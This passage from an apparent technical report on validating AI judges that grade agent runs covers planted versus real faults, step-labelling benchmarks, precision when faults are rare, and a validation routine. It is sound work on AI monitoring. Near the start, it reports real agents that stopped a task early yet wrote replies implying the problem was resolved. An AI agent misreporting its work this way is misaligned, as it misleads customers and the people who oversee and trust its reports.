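The step judge caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same session, but fewer than half of the real ones. The planted version ends with a message that the agent is looking into the matter. In the seven real runs that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that sounded as if the problem were resolved. The program that planted the faults never produces such a reply.

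The reply judge's flag rates on the two groups differed by 46 percentage points, and the step judge's differed by 38. With only 13 faulty runs, the gap between the judges means little, but the results don't show that the step judge's large lead on planted faults carries over to these runs. Some of the 47 other runs may be faulty too, because the rule checker can't detect wrong tools or invented promises. The step judge flagged four of those 47, and all four contain a repeated call.

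A test with planted faults can also make a check look better than it is. Mohammadi wrote an extra rule that required runs to match the script's exact sequence of calls. It caught all 50 wrong-tool faults without a false alarm on the clean runs, but flagged 27 of the 47 real runs that the checker had passed.

Both of Mohammadi's models were released in 2024 and are small and old by late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about current judges. The score of zero still applies, because any judge that sees only the request and the reply will, on average, score zero on faults that leave both unchanged.

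Other tests plant faults in similar ways. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, defines nine alterations for agent runs:

- changing the value of an argument
- removing a required argument
- adding a meaningless argument
- swapping one tool for another
- inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist
- deleting a step from the middle
- changing a tool's result
- cutting the run off halfway
- repeating steps to make the run longer

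The judge then chooses between the altered run and the original, in both orders. KC reports judge results only for altered texts. With ten texts per language, Qwen2.5 7B preferred the original 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. The list for agents is useful by itself, but the method assumes that an alteration always makes a run worse. Deleting an unnecessary lookup, for example, could improve it, so people should check a sample of the altered runs. Choosing between two runs is also easier than deciding whether a single run contains a fault.

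### Twenty judges on real agent steps

AgentProcessBench tests judges against human labels. Fan and colleagues had five models attempt 200 tasks in question answering, web research, tool calling and customer service. Experts labelled each step +1 (correct), 0 (neutral) or −1 (incorrect), and also gave −1 to later steps that depended on an error. Twenty judges then read each whole run and labelled all its steps.

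| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | Runs with the first error correctly placed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The last column also counts a run as correct if the judge and the experts both found no error.

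These scores are less impressive than they look, because most steps were correct. Going by the published averages, a judge that labelled every step +1 would get about 63% of them right. Eight of the twenty judges did worse, all of them open models, including Llama 3.3 70B.

Fan and colleagues looked more closely at Gemini 3 Flash, the best proprietary judge, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best open one. Both gave +1 too often, Qwen more than Gemini. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and the judges frequently labelled them correct. Fan and colleagues suggest that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later in the run. But these judges had access to the later steps, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. The benchmark's definition of "neutral" also leaves more to the judge's discretion than a definition based on facts.

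To make the work easier, the researchers showed the annotators suggested labels from three models, and the annotators may have drifted towards them. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps, compared with 89.1% between the original annotators. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the task easier, but mild anchoring would also produce a five-point drop, and this comparison can't rule that out. Since people working without suggestions reached only 84.1%, Gemini's 81.6% may be close to the highest score that these labels can measure.

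The rule for dependent errors didn't help every judge. The researchers used step labels to help choose the best of eight attempts at each research task, with and without the rule. Dropping it lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, but raised it from 49.1% to 52.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in ordinary mode. The percentages imply 53 tasks, so the changes amount to seven, three and two tasks, and only the first is large enough to take seriously.

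### Finding the first error in mathematics

ProcessBench, published in December 2024, made finding the first error a standard test. It contains about 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, and experts marked the earliest wrong step in each or declared the whole solution correct. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of faulty solutions in which the judge correctly identifies the faulty step, and b is the share of correct solutions it passes. A judge that passes everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so it scores 0.

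In the comparison table in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, is still well ahead with 87.9, while GPT-4o scores 61.9. The best scorer trained for the paper, with 14 billion parameters, reached 75.8. The table includes no prompted judges from 2026, so it doesn't show what a current one can do. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026), the best scorer with about 7 billion parameters reached 73.6. Gan and colleagues' method, which tracks whether the reasoning so far is valid, scored lower overall than an existing scorer trained on far more step labels.

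GPRM is also relevant to deciding how much of a run to hide from a judge. When it scores a step, it sees the later steps and its own earlier verdicts, rather than only the steps up to that point. In one analysis, adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which it named the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to detours that look like mistakes until a later step uses them. But the advantage nearly disappears on ProcessBench, where GenPRM, a 7-billion-parameter scorer that doesn't see later steps, scored 74.3, the same as the 4-billion-parameter version of GPRM and 1.5 points below the larger version.

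A step judge has to decide whether a step was justified when the agent took it. A ProcessBench score for a judge that reads the whole solution doesn't measure this, and seeing the ending may well make the first error easier to find. The test should give the judge the same information and the same question it will get in practice.

The test should also use the same kind of material that the judge will score. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, had people label 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems and found that judges and trained scorers were both much weaker on these than on mathematics. The prompted judges tended to report errors that weren't there, while the trained scorers tended to miss real ones. Pisano and Navigli found a more extreme case in planning puzzles, where a program can check exactly whether each move is allowed and leads towards the goal. One scorer with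 56.5 on ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark, passed every sound sequence of moves but found the first fault in only 0.8% of the faulty ones. The puzzles' stilted, machine-written wording may have contributed, but a developer who relied on the mathematics score would not have known about this weakness.

### Verdicts on whole runs

Some well-known benchmarks of agent judges don't test step scores. For AgentRewardBench, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents, and experts recorded whether each run succeeded, had side effects or got stuck in a loop. None of the twelve judges had a precision above 69.8%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge labeled successful had failed. TRAIL (2025) is closer to step judging because the judge has to locate problems within an agent's trace.

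Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, adapted the AgentRewardBench judge to phone agents and tested it on 931 runs. Its accuracy ranged from 82.8% with GPT-5-mini to 89.3% with Gemini 3 Flash. These figures aren't evidence of progress since 2025, because the earlier results measured precision, and on different tasks. Accuracy on whole runs also wouldn't show that the judge can score individual steps.

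### How rare faults ruin precision

Most test sets contain far more faults than ordinary work does. Three quarters of Mohammadi's runs were faulty, while a support desk might see faults in 5% of its runs. Even if the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, its precision (the share of its flags that are right) falls sharply when faults are rarer.

If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, Mohammadi's step judge, with its recall of 85.7%, would catch about 43 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, the upper limit after 100 clean runs without a false alarm, it would wrongly flag about 34 of the 950 sound runs. Its precision would then be about 0.55, meaning that nearly half of its flags would be wrong. The reply judge's precision would be 0.09.

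This table shows the precision of a judge with 85.7% recall. The middle column uses the unrounded limit of 3.62%.

| Share of runs that are faulty | 1% false alarms | 3.62% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 96% | 90% |
| 20% | 96% | 86% | 68% |
| 5% | 82% | 55% | 31% |
| 1% | 46% | 19% | 8% |

AgentRewardBench reports an example of low precision. A judge running on GPT-4o mini detected up to 76% of the runs with side effects, but only about 7% of the runs it flagged had them.

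A developer can calculate how many test runs they need from the precision they want. To be reasonably sure that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, they would need about 367 clean runs with no false alarms. The rate has to be measured per run, not per step, because every step in a run is another chance for a false alarm.

A judge with low precision can still be useful. If a person reviewed every flagged run, the shop in the example would check 77 runs instead of 1,000 and find 43 of the 50 faults. But if the software automatically reversed every flagged refund, 34 customers would lose money they were owed.

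### A validation routine

A developer can combine human labels and planted faults in one routine. The routine begins after the rubric and the view are fixed, because changing either means starting again.

1. **Label a random sample.** Two people label each step separately, without seeing the outcome, the judge's verdict or each other's labels. They should have the same view as the judge. The reviewers for OSWorld-Pro also labelled independently.
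2. **Measure agreement on each criterion.** Report kappa, the share of real failures that the judge caught and the share of sound steps that it failed. Compare the judge's agreement with the labellers to the labellers' agreement with each other.
3. **Judge clean and faulty pairs.** Start from real runs that people have confirmed as correct, plant one fault in each, and calculate paired discrimination separately for every type of fault.
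4. **Reveal the outcome to a copy of the judge.** Give it the same steps twice, once with a good ending and once with a bad one, and compare its verdicts.
5. **Reorder the criteria.** If several criteria share a call, run the same calls with the criteria in a different order, as in the tests for rubric interference.
6. **Repeat the unchanged calls.** This shows how many verdicts change by chance, which the developer subtracts from the changes in steps 4 and 5.

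Evaluators need to measure agreement for each criterion because a high overall rate can hide a serious failure. In a constructed example, people and the judge each apply the refund rubric's five criteria to 100 refunds, giving 500 verdicts each. Ten refunds lack an eligibility check. The judge wrongly passes eight of them on that criterion but gets everything else right, so it agrees with people on 98.4% of the verdicts. On eligibility alone, agreement is still 92%, but kappa is only 0.31, and the judge catches just two of the ten faults that matter most to the shop.

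A random sample contains few failures if faults are rare. If 5% of steps fail, 300 labelled steps will include about 15 failures. A judge that caught 12 of them would have a measured recall of 80%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 96%. The developer can label extra steps that look suspicious, but then has to weight the results, as LUCID's correction does.

Planted faults can fill some of this gap, particularly for dangerous faults that the sample may not contain. They should resemble the faults that people found in the real runs. If the labellers find agents that stop early and write a convincing reply, the planted early stops should also end with a convincing reply. To plant a skipped eligibility check, the developer deletes the call and its result, and makes sure that nothing later in the run refers to them.

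The outcome test is useful even when the normal prompt hides the outcome, because it shows how much damage a leak would do. Revealing the outcome can raise a judge's apparent accuracy, as it did with the software tests, so the developer should measure how the judge's verdicts change instead of its accuracy. For the refund's eligibility criterion, the developer tells one copy of the judge that the order later turned out to qualify and another that it didn't. If the first copy passes more refunds than the second, and the difference is larger than the variation between repeated calls, the outcome is influencing how the judge grades the step.

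The developer should keep the test set and rerun the whole routine when the judge model changes. In the phone-agent tests, Wang and colleagues found that switching models changed the same judging method's accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 points. The switch could also reverse the type of mistake, since one model was mostly too strict and another mostly too lenient.

A judge's verdicts can change even when its model doesn't. Between August and October, Mohammadi updated the software that ran Qwen2.5 14B but kept the model, prompts and settings the same. The step judge gave the same verdict as before on 392 of 400 runs, but the reply judge did so on only 289. A team that rents its judge from a provider may not hear about such updates, so it should also rerun part of the test set on a fixed schedule.
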